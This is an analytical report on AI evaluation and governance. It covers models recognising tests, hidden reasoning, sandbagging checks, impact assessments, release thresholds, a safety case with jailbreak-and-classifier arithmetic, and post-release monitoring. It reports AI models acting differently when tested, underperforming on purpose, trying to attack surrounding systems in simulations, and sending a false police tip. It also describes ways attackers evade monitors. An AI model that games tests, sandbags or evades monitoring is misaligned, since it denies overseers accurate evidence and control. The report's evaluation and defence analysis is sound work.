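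This is a reasonable objection. A choice influenced by awareness could be better than the model's usual conduct, worse, or different only in wording, so the 43% can't be used to adjust any of the failure rates. A regime could require developers to publish separate failure rates for runs above and below the cut-off, and to repeat a sample of scenarios after changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from Mythos 5.2's own conduct is low. These figures would show how much of that judgement depends on tests the model recognised.

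### Reading the model's reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Evaluators read it to see whether the model noticed the test and why it chose as it did. In the hospital scenario, a model could write "the administrator would want me to ask" or "this is probably a trap" before making the same good decision, but the first is much better evidence that it will behave well in real use.

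The written reasoning is useful only if it contains the thinking that matters, and models can increasingly solve problems without it. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. A model that can do that much mathematics without writing it down can probably also notice a test without mentioning it.

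A model's written reasons can also be wrong, as when Mythos 5 claimed that its targets were simulated. Even counting comments about being tested is difficult. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed this mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently. A written suspicion is therefore good evidence that the model considered whether it was being tested, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model didn't.

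Researchers at AISI expect the problem to grow. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found many of the properties behind monitorability weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Outside testers are starting to examine monitorability at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to raw written reasoning, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes a check of whether reasoning about undermining safety measures would be detectable.

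### Reading the model's internal activity

A model computes large sets of numbers that represent what it is processing. Researchers can record these numbers during known tests and real use, and look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then check for that pattern in a new run, even if the model writes nothing about being tested. This kind of analysis indicated that Mythos Preview internally represented that it might be in a test, without writing so, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behaviour suite, according to the same wiki page.

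Researchers can also suppress the pattern and run the scenario again. If the model then uses the administrator's password more often, its earlier restraint probably depended on recognising the test. Anthropic ran experiments like this on Mythos Preview. They test the cause more directly than sorting transcripts does, and they don't rely on the model's own explanation.

However, a pattern that separates tests from real use may reflect some other difference between them, such as tidier prompts. Suppressing it may also disturb the model in other ways, so researchers need to suppress an unrelated pattern of similar strength as a control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

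### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test can also distort capability results by doing worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Grey and Segerie cite research in which models could be made to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. This shows that selective underperformance is possible, but not that released models do it unprompted. Realistic scenarios help little here, because a set of virology questions or a hacking exercise with a hidden flag is obviously a test.

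Evaluators can compare a model's score with the score they would expect from its other results. Suppose that, based on its general biology scores, they expect it to answer 70% of 300 questions on dangerous biology correctly, but it gets only 45% right. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. But the cause may still be innocent. The model may have refused some questions, or the developer may have removed dangerous material from its training data.

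Further training can help separate these possibilities. The evaluators train the model on 100 correct answers and test it on different questions. If the score jumps to nearly 70%, the model probably had the knowledge already, since 100 answers could hardly teach the subject. If the score barely moves, a gap in knowledge is more likely, though the training may have failed to bring out a hidden ability.

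Evaluators can also vary the incentive by giving the model the same questions with and without a statement that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use. A clear drop with the statement would reveal underperformance, but a steady score would rule out only a response to that incentive. Anthropic checked for sandbagging during its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and the August *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also considers "diffuse" sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse across a large body of work. This would be harder to catch than a low score on one test, because no single result would look suspicious.

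## Assessing the effects on people and institutions

A model could pass every capability and behaviour test and still do harm in the office that uses it. Suppose a government agency that pays disability benefits buys a system built on a general-purpose model. The system summarises each application and recommends approval or refusal, and an officer makes the decision. Testing the model alone can show how often the summaries leave out a medical fact, but it takes an impact assessment to find out whether officers notice the omission, whether the old process missed more, which applicants lose money, and how someone can get a wrong refusal reversed.

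### Three layers of evidence

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers by how much context they include. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, such as training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system. The systemic impact layer covers effects on larger structures, such as a public service, the economy or the natural environment.

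At the benefits agency, a capability evaluation counts the omissions in the model's summaries. A human interaction evaluation gives officers summaries with known omissions, under their normal workload, and records how many they catch. If the model omits a decisive fact in 5% of cases and officers catch four fifths of the omissions, 1% of decisions are made without a decisive fact. If officers come to trust the summaries and catch only one fifth, the figure rises to 4%, although the model hasn't changed. A systemic evaluation might examine whether people with certain conditions stop applying, or whether appeals overwhelm the tribunals.

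Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Before release, they have no data on the system's wider effects, but they can make forecasts or study comparable technologies.

Few evaluations reach the outer two layers. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and 2023 and found that most examined the model in isolation. Even well-studied risks had narrow coverage. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured bias by testing associations between two genders and occupations.

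*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored their detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for these topics, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. More worryingly, the average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the first figure covers only four models. One employee of a developer told the researchers that companies leave the subject out to avoid looking bad. The study also excluded effects that depend on how people use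 a model, so it provides little evidence about the outer layers.

A newer project, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, using 809 measures of helpful or harmful conduct. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. When experts reviewed a sample, most of them agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. Simulation is an inexpensive way to find problems such as models that encourage dependence. But because the users are simulated, the scores measure only the models' conduct and not its effects on people, such as loneliness.

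### How an assessment proceeds

The assessors first describe how the system is used. For the benefits agency, they record who sees the recommendation, how long officers have for each file, and how the agency decided cases before. They need the last item to have something to compare the new system with.

Next they identify everyone the system could affect, including applicants, carers, the doctors who write the medical reports, the officers, and people who might give up before applying. The assessors then consult these groups, preferably before anyone decides what to measure. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that frontline workers and community members seldom get to shape the measures, even when organisers involve them. Applicants might care most about delay,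 or about the chance to explain a condition by telephone, but an accuracy score measures neither. Consultation also takes people's time, and some groups may not want an agency to collect more data about them.

Estimating severity and likelihood is harder. A common method is to multiply an outcome's severity by its probability, but the result is an average, which can hide who bears the harm. The invented figures below describe a year of decisions at the agency. One applicant in ten sends medical evidence in an unusual format, which the model reads badly.

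| Applicants | Number | Wrongly refused before | Wrongly refused with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidence | 36,000 | 1,440 (4%) | 880 (2.4%) |
| Unusual evidence | 4,000 | 160 (4%) | 320 (8%) |
| All | 40,000 | 1,600 (4%) | 1,200 (3%) |

The system prevents 400 wrongful refusals a year overall but doubles the number for one group. An assessor who looked only at the total would recommend the system without changes.

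Assessors may also leave out a group because its treatment is hard to measure. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, covering race, ethnicity and sex. At the National Academies workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said advocates had asked why the law omitted disability and were told it would be too hard to measure. An assessment should at least list the harms that nobody could measure, so that readers don't assume those harms didn't occur.

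The agency then chooses its safeguards. It could send files with unusual evidence straight to an officer, without a recommendation, and let applicants appeal to someone who has not seen the system's advice. Finally, it publishes the assessment and revisits it when the model, the applicants or the officers' workload change. Data collected continuously from users can show when the assessment needs updating.

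### A score from Canada

Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment of this kind for automated decision systems and convert the answers into a number. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The score is

- the risk points, if the project has less than 80% of the mitigation points
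- 0.85 × the risk points, if it has 80% or more

The department divides the score by 169. A result up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and above that is Level IV (very high). Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement in decisions.

Suppose the benefits system has 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, it just misses the deduction, and its score is

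90 ÷ 169 = 53%, or Level III

With one more mitigation point, the score becomes

(0.85 × 90) ÷ 169 = 45%, or Level II

One extra point for mitigation, out of 77, therefore moves the project down a level.

In one real case, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rated a system that helps sort employment insurance work at Level I, which required neither peer review nor a notice. The system had 30 risk points, and its 29 mitigation points were too few to qualify for the deduction. The department appears to have used an older questionnaire, but 30 points would still be only 18% of today's maximum.

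The score depends as much on how the questions are weighted as on the answers. Questions about the system's effects on people's rights, health, income and surroundings are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A project with the maximum for its effects and zero elsewhere would score 31%, which counts as moderate impact. A real project would also get points in other areas, but the calculation shows how far good data practices can offset severe effects.

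Missing information can also lower the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. If the benefits agency could not answer questions worth six of its 90 points because the supplier would not share the details, its score would fall to 84 points, or 49.7%, and it would reach Level II without improving anything. Unknown answers to risk questions should receive the highest score instead.

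The published answers may reveal some of these problems, but the department's duties depend on the total. An alternative is to rate each right separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, May 2026) sets out such a method for EU-funded research projects. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), it rates likelihood and severity on four-level scales for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. A severe risk to one right then stays visible however well the project does on the others. Officials would find it harder to rank hundreds of projects this way, but they could base the duties on the worst rating.

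### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will soon require many organisations that use AI, which the Act calls deployers, to carry out assessments for certain high-risk uses. Public bodies must complete an assessment before they first use such a system, as must private organisations that provide public services such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice (Recital 96). The duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

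This leaves gaps. A private manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI is exempt because it doesn't provide a public service, even though the Act treats that use as high-risk. Systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are also exempt.

Article 27 requires the deployer to describe six things: the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It does not require a comparison with the previous process, so the benefits agency could comply without finding out whether its officers made more mistakes before it used the system. It also does not require consultation or publication. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national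 body that supervises such products.

The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made the compliance burden heavier than expected. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire that deployers will have to use once it is final. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the draft on one of their systems. That trial would be a good opportunity to add a question about the comparison.

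### What field studies and comparison groups add

Most assessments rely on forecasts, and only studies of real users can check those forecasts. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate output, which benchmarks can measure, from the longer-term consequences of using it. They argue that evaluators have to study people using an AI assistant in a realistic setting to find out whether it improves their work.

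A school experiment shows that immediate output can be misleading. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, divided nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used the same model with instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. During practice, the chat group did 48% better than the textbook group, and the hint group did 127% better. But in an exam without AI, the chat group did 17% worse than the textbook group, while the hint group did about the same.

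Without the textbook group, the school would have seen practice scores rise and might have considered both tools a success. Both tools used GPT-4, so the harm depended on how the model was set up, and a test of its mathematics could not have predicted the difference.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people.

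This result does not show that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers chose the voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so if everyone had become lonelier over the four weeks, the researchers could not have told whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible. With about 327 people in each group, a simple comparison between all the text users and all the users of one voice would reliably detect only differences of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). A smaller effect could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

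Employers can get a comparison group without a formal experiment by introducing a system gradually. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant at different times, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The assistant helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The design is weaker than random assignment because managers may have chosen who went first. The study also covers only one company, so it can't show what happens to hiring or wages when a whole industry adopts such tools.

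The benefits agency could run its own trial by using the system for a random half of its applications. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 4% to 8% among people with unusual evidence, it would need about 550 such applicants in each half. Since they make up a tenth of applicants, the trial would need about 11,000 applications, or more than three months' work. A two-week pilot would probably miss the problem. Someone would also have to re-examine the decisions, without knowing which half each came from, to determine which refusals were wrong.

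Field studies are slow, and developers have since replaced the models used in all three. Their results are better evidence about a type of use, such as giving students ready answers to homework, than about any current model. At the National Academies workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University recommended randomised trials lasting years for systems that predict people's behaviour, because a prediction can change the person it concerns. An agency can't wait years before every update, but it can keep a small comparison group after launch.

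### Dividing the duty between developer and deployer

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, and the deployer cannot inspect the model's inner workings. For example, a benefits agency that deploys the model knows its officers and applicants but not why the model misreads some medical evidence. The developer could investigate the fault but may not know that the agency uses the model.

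The developer could assess everything, since it has the most expertise and a single study could serve thousands of deployers. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers can begin with hypothetical uses and give priority to the most dangerous. But a developer assessing a hypothetical benefits office would still have to guess how tired the officers are and whether applicants can reach a human being. In the school experiment, the decisive difference was in the instructions that someone added to a finished model.

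Placing the whole duty on the deployer has the opposite weakness. Canada's system comes close to doing this, since the department answers questions about the algorithm even when it bought the product. Small deployers also lack statisticians, and if 300 town councils bought the same system, each would repeat much of the same work.

Weidinger and colleagues prefer to divide the work by layer. Developers would be mainly responsible for assessing capability, companies that build applications for assessing human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for assessing systemic impact. Giving systemic impact to a body that can see many deployers makes sense. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, almost nobody is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same errors, 5% of creditworthy people can't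 borrow from any of them. Each lender's own assessment would show the same 5% error rate in both cases.

Article 27 divides the duty more simply. The deployer assesses the effects using information from the provider, the company that supplies the high-risk system. In similar cases, the deployer may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Reuse would spare the 300 councils a lot of work, but two systems are similar only if their users and instructions match as well as their underlying model. The provider may also have built its product on another company's model and know little more about that model than the deployer does.

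The division by layer is the best of these, provided that developers and deployers share information with each other. The developer should give deployers results for different languages and groups of people, warn them before it changes the model, and let them test it. Deployers should report harmful outcomes back to the developer. A developer that also runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, should assess how people interact with it, which OpenAI's trial with MIT shows is possible.

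### Whether assessments change decisions

An assessment can satisfy every formal requirement without changing the project. If it is published, outsiders can still use it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how the immigration agency's algorithms affect decisions about his clients. This helps people challenge a system already in use, but it doesn't show that the assessment influenced the agency's decision to adopt the system.

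Early results from New York's hiring law were discouraging. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found bias audits from only 18, fewer than 5%. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. An audit requirement that leaves this decision to employers may not even produce the audits.

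Voluntary assessment is unlikely to do better. An employee of one AI company told Reuel and colleagues that social evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are compulsory. This suggests that a mandate would produce more assessments, but it doesn't suggest that managers would act on them.

Regulators could find out fairly easily whether impact assessments change the systems they cover. Canadian departments complete the impact assessment questionnaire at the start of the design and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final version. If they published both, with a note of what had changed and why, anyone could see whether the department had dropped a use, added an appeal or merely reworded its answers. If dozens of assessments led to no changes, that would be strong evidence that the process had become a formality.

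## Turning the evidence into a release decision

Canada's impact questionnaire at least converts a score into duties. Frontier developers need a similar step, because test results alone don't determine whether to release a model. The same cyber score could justify a public launch, a launch limited to approved customers, or no launch, depending on the limit the developer set beforehand and how well its safeguards work.

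### Limits, margins and deciders

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has a cyber threshold called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The definition describes a real danger, but people can disagree about what "many" means, so testers also need to say in advance which result on which test would count.

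A developer should act before a model reaches the limit, because weak elicitation hides some of its ability and because models improve before the next test. A simple rule covers both:

action level = limit ÷ (elicitation factor × growth factor)

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once it can do tasks that take a professional 160 hours. Outsiders with better tools might double the time horizon that testers measure, and the best models' time horizons double every 3.6 months. With tests every 180 days, horizons grow by a factor of about 3.1 between tests, so the developer should act when the measured horizon reaches about 26 hours. With tests every 120 days, it could wait until about 37 hours. A developer that tests every new model before using it needs a much smaller growth factor, which only has to cover better tools and techniques for the same model.

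Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer of this kind, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). The company dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic now relies on informal estimates. But not knowing the right margin is a reason to choose a generous one. The EU Code of Practice requires a margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that attackers get around.

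The developer then judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, writes down the argument, and gives it to someone with the authority to block the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. If the argument depends heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it too. Naming the people who decide makes them accountable, although a chief executive is also responsible for revenue.

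### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework also obliged OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger because it makes uncertainty enough reason for caution.

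OpenAI was also responding to its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

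On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

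OpenAI decided at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. It first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. The evidence on ability is strong, since a working exploit proves that the model can write one, but the evidence on conduct is harder to assess. In simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. If there were 100 runs, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

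OpenAI wrote the limit, judged its own safeguards and made the decision. Even so, the written limit let outsiders see why the company had delayed. Anthropic's pause in November is harder to judge. The company stopped general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also delayed its next model by six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). A statement like that means more if the company publishes what it would count as satisfactory progress.

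### A safety case for one cyber claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer breaks one claim into steps and gives the evidence for each, so that readers can find the weakest step. For Astra, the claim might be that criminals without approved access can't use it to write a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a well-protected system. The developer of a weaker model could argue that the model can't write such an exploit. OpenAI's own tests rule out that argument for Astra, so its safety case depends on safeguards.

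| Step in the argument | Evidence from OpenAI | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its filters stop harmful requests | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, and classifiers add a second check | Attackers retry or invent new methods |
| Monitoring stops attackers who get through before they finish | For high-risk users, monitors look at a wider context to catch abuse | Attackers spread the work over many accounts |
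| Only trusted people get the advanced cyber abilities | Access begins with a small group of testers | A criminal takes over an approved account |
| Nobody steals the model | Encryption, isolated test environments and restricted networks | An intruder or employee gets around the controls |

The first step is the most likely to fail. The model doesn't refuse 8.5% of jailbreak attempts, which leaves the classifiers to stop them. If the classifiers stop 95% of those, about one attempt in 235 succeeds. If OpenAI closes each account after ten attempts, an attacker with one account has a 4% chance of getting a harmful answer, while an attacker with 25 accounts has about a two-in-three chance. This calculation assumes the 95% figure, and also assumes that the attempts are independent of each other and that the two layers fail independently. Without that independence, a jailbreak that gets past both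 the model and the classifiers would work almost every time.

The case should therefore rest mainly on the second step. A working exploit usually takes many exchanges, which gives the monitors many chances to detect it, so OpenAI's most valuable evidence would be the share of complete simulated attacks that the monitors stopped in time. A good safety case should also include the findings that would invalidate it. For example, OpenAI could commit to restricting Astra again if an outside team completed an exploit through ordinary accounts within a week.

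### Company limits, risk reports and official approval

Most developers' frameworks, like OpenAI's, set capability limits that trigger particular measures. The EU Code of Practice builds on this design. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance and to release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. METR (2025) published a template for such frameworks, with sections on accepting risk and on how soon a model might reach a higher tier. The burden of proof is nominally on the developer. But each developer also chooses how much risk to accept, so two companies could follow the Code, get identical results and make opposite decisions.

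A risk report opens that choice to criticism. Under the Massachusetts Senate amendment, a large developer would have to explain how its models could cause a catastrophe, what it has done to prevent this and how much risk of each type remains. It would have to update the report at least every 180 days and compare each risk with its previous level. The report would need enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the risk.

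Under that standard, a developer could not just assert that its filters stop "nearly all" attacks. It would have to report the number of attempts, the results and the rule for counting failures. However, the standard covers how well the developer explains the risk and doesn't limit how much risk is acceptable, so critics would still bear the burden of getting a dangerous release stopped.

Anthropic adopted risk reports in February 2026 and publishes one every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits justify the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. He considers halting development infeasible and undesirable.

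Requiring approval before release puts the whole burden on the developer, because a model stays off the market until an authority accepts the evidence. Torchbearer Community, an AI safety campaign group, points out that makers of drugs and aircraft already have to demonstrate safety first. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, provided those third parties govern all the relevant developers.

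The main danger is an authority that decides arbitrarily. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the concern involved a jailbreak. It replied that testers, including the government's own, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. This was an emergency order against released models, but an approval system without published standards would also leave developers guessing. The authority would need its own limit fixed in advance, a deadline, and a duty to give reasons.

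Approval also delays useful models, including those that defenders need. The case for requiring approval is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible, as with open weights, or where a model has exceeded its developer's highest limit. For other models, a good risk report may be enough if a regulator can intervene later.

### Warnings that nobody has to act on

Gabriel Alfour argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* that evaluations make sense only where regulation forces companies to act on them. Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. He thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction, and that evaluators have reversed this burden of proof by letting development continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous.

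Readers who replied to the essay pointed out that relevant laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. This answers only part of the objection, because the American state laws mainly require disclosure. Astra's delay shows that a test result can hold up a release, but the tests and the rule were the company's own.

Other replies defend evaluation as groundwork for regulation, because lawmakers can more easily make a test compulsory if competent testers already exist. One reader drew a comparison with American drug regulation, where the government gained its strongest powers in 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that even bad evaluations provide some information if people understand what they measure. But a reader sympathetic to Alfour worried that telling officials a model can't yet cause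 a catastrophe makes them complacent.

The groundwork argument is the most convincing, because an authority that demands proof of safety needs tests to judge the proof. The disagreement is about whether a developer could ever supply that proof. Alfour notes that AISI does not designate any system as safe. If no evidence could be sufficient, a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban, which Alfour wants for superintelligence. Someone who thinks the evidence can be good enough for some models should still accept his narrower point that a bad result needs a consequence.

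### Limits that change as models approach them

Attaching a consequence to a limit also does little if the company can move the limit. Anthropic's policy once included a limit for models able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the limit, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

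Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the limit with a higher one, set at AI that compresses two years of progress into a single year. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also removed the promise to make that case and the implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

The new limit is demanding. In the policy's example, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain, so if computing power still grew only threefold, methods would have to improve 27-fold. In July Anthropic added that a model does not cross the limit if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to its normal rate, the model would not cross the limit even though AI had doubled the pace.

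Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace, and that it had been reluctant to declare that a model had crossed a limit because of the burdens that would follow. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the rewrite more favourably, partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and that the old policy had an escape clause. Still, Anthropic removed the limit just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it. Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.

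OpenAI is revising its framework too. It announced the revision on 18 August, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached Critical, and explained that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But in September it still judged Astra by the existing limit. A regulator could make that practice compulsory. Developers could update their limits, but they would have to assess any model already in training against both the old and new limits and publish both results.

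## Monitoring use and reporting incidents

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends on monitors that stop attackers before they finish an exploit. Simulated attacks give some idea of how well the monitors work, but only real use can reveal what the simulations left out. Developers therefore need a system for monitoring their models after release, and they should be required to report serious incidents to the authorities.

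### From logs to action

Monitoring starts with a log. If someone uses a model to look for flaws in a hospital's servers, investigators need a record of the user's requests, the model's answers, the commands it ran, the time and the exact version of the model. Companies also need to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. In 2026 Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone.

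Automatic classifiers then check each conversation, often while it is still under way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one the company built for its own test environments. It looks for a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In a customer product, blocking this quickly means that every false alarm interrupts somebody's legitimate work.

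A classifier finds only the kinds of harm its designers thought of, and it can miss a pattern that is spread over many accounts. Grouping similar conversations helps with both problems. Anthropic's version comes from *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system built to study use without having staff read the conversations. A model first summarizes each conversation. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together. Another model gives each group a title and a description, and the system sorts the groups from broad subjects to narrow ones.

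Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The first model leaves private details out of its summaries, and the system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. The second model leaves private details out of its descriptions, and a last check removes any description that still contains them. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. In a separate test of 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a developer could process 10 million conversations a day for about $1.8 million a year.

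Anthropic's safety team uses Clio without the minimum group size or the last privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Used this way, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and the company removed them.

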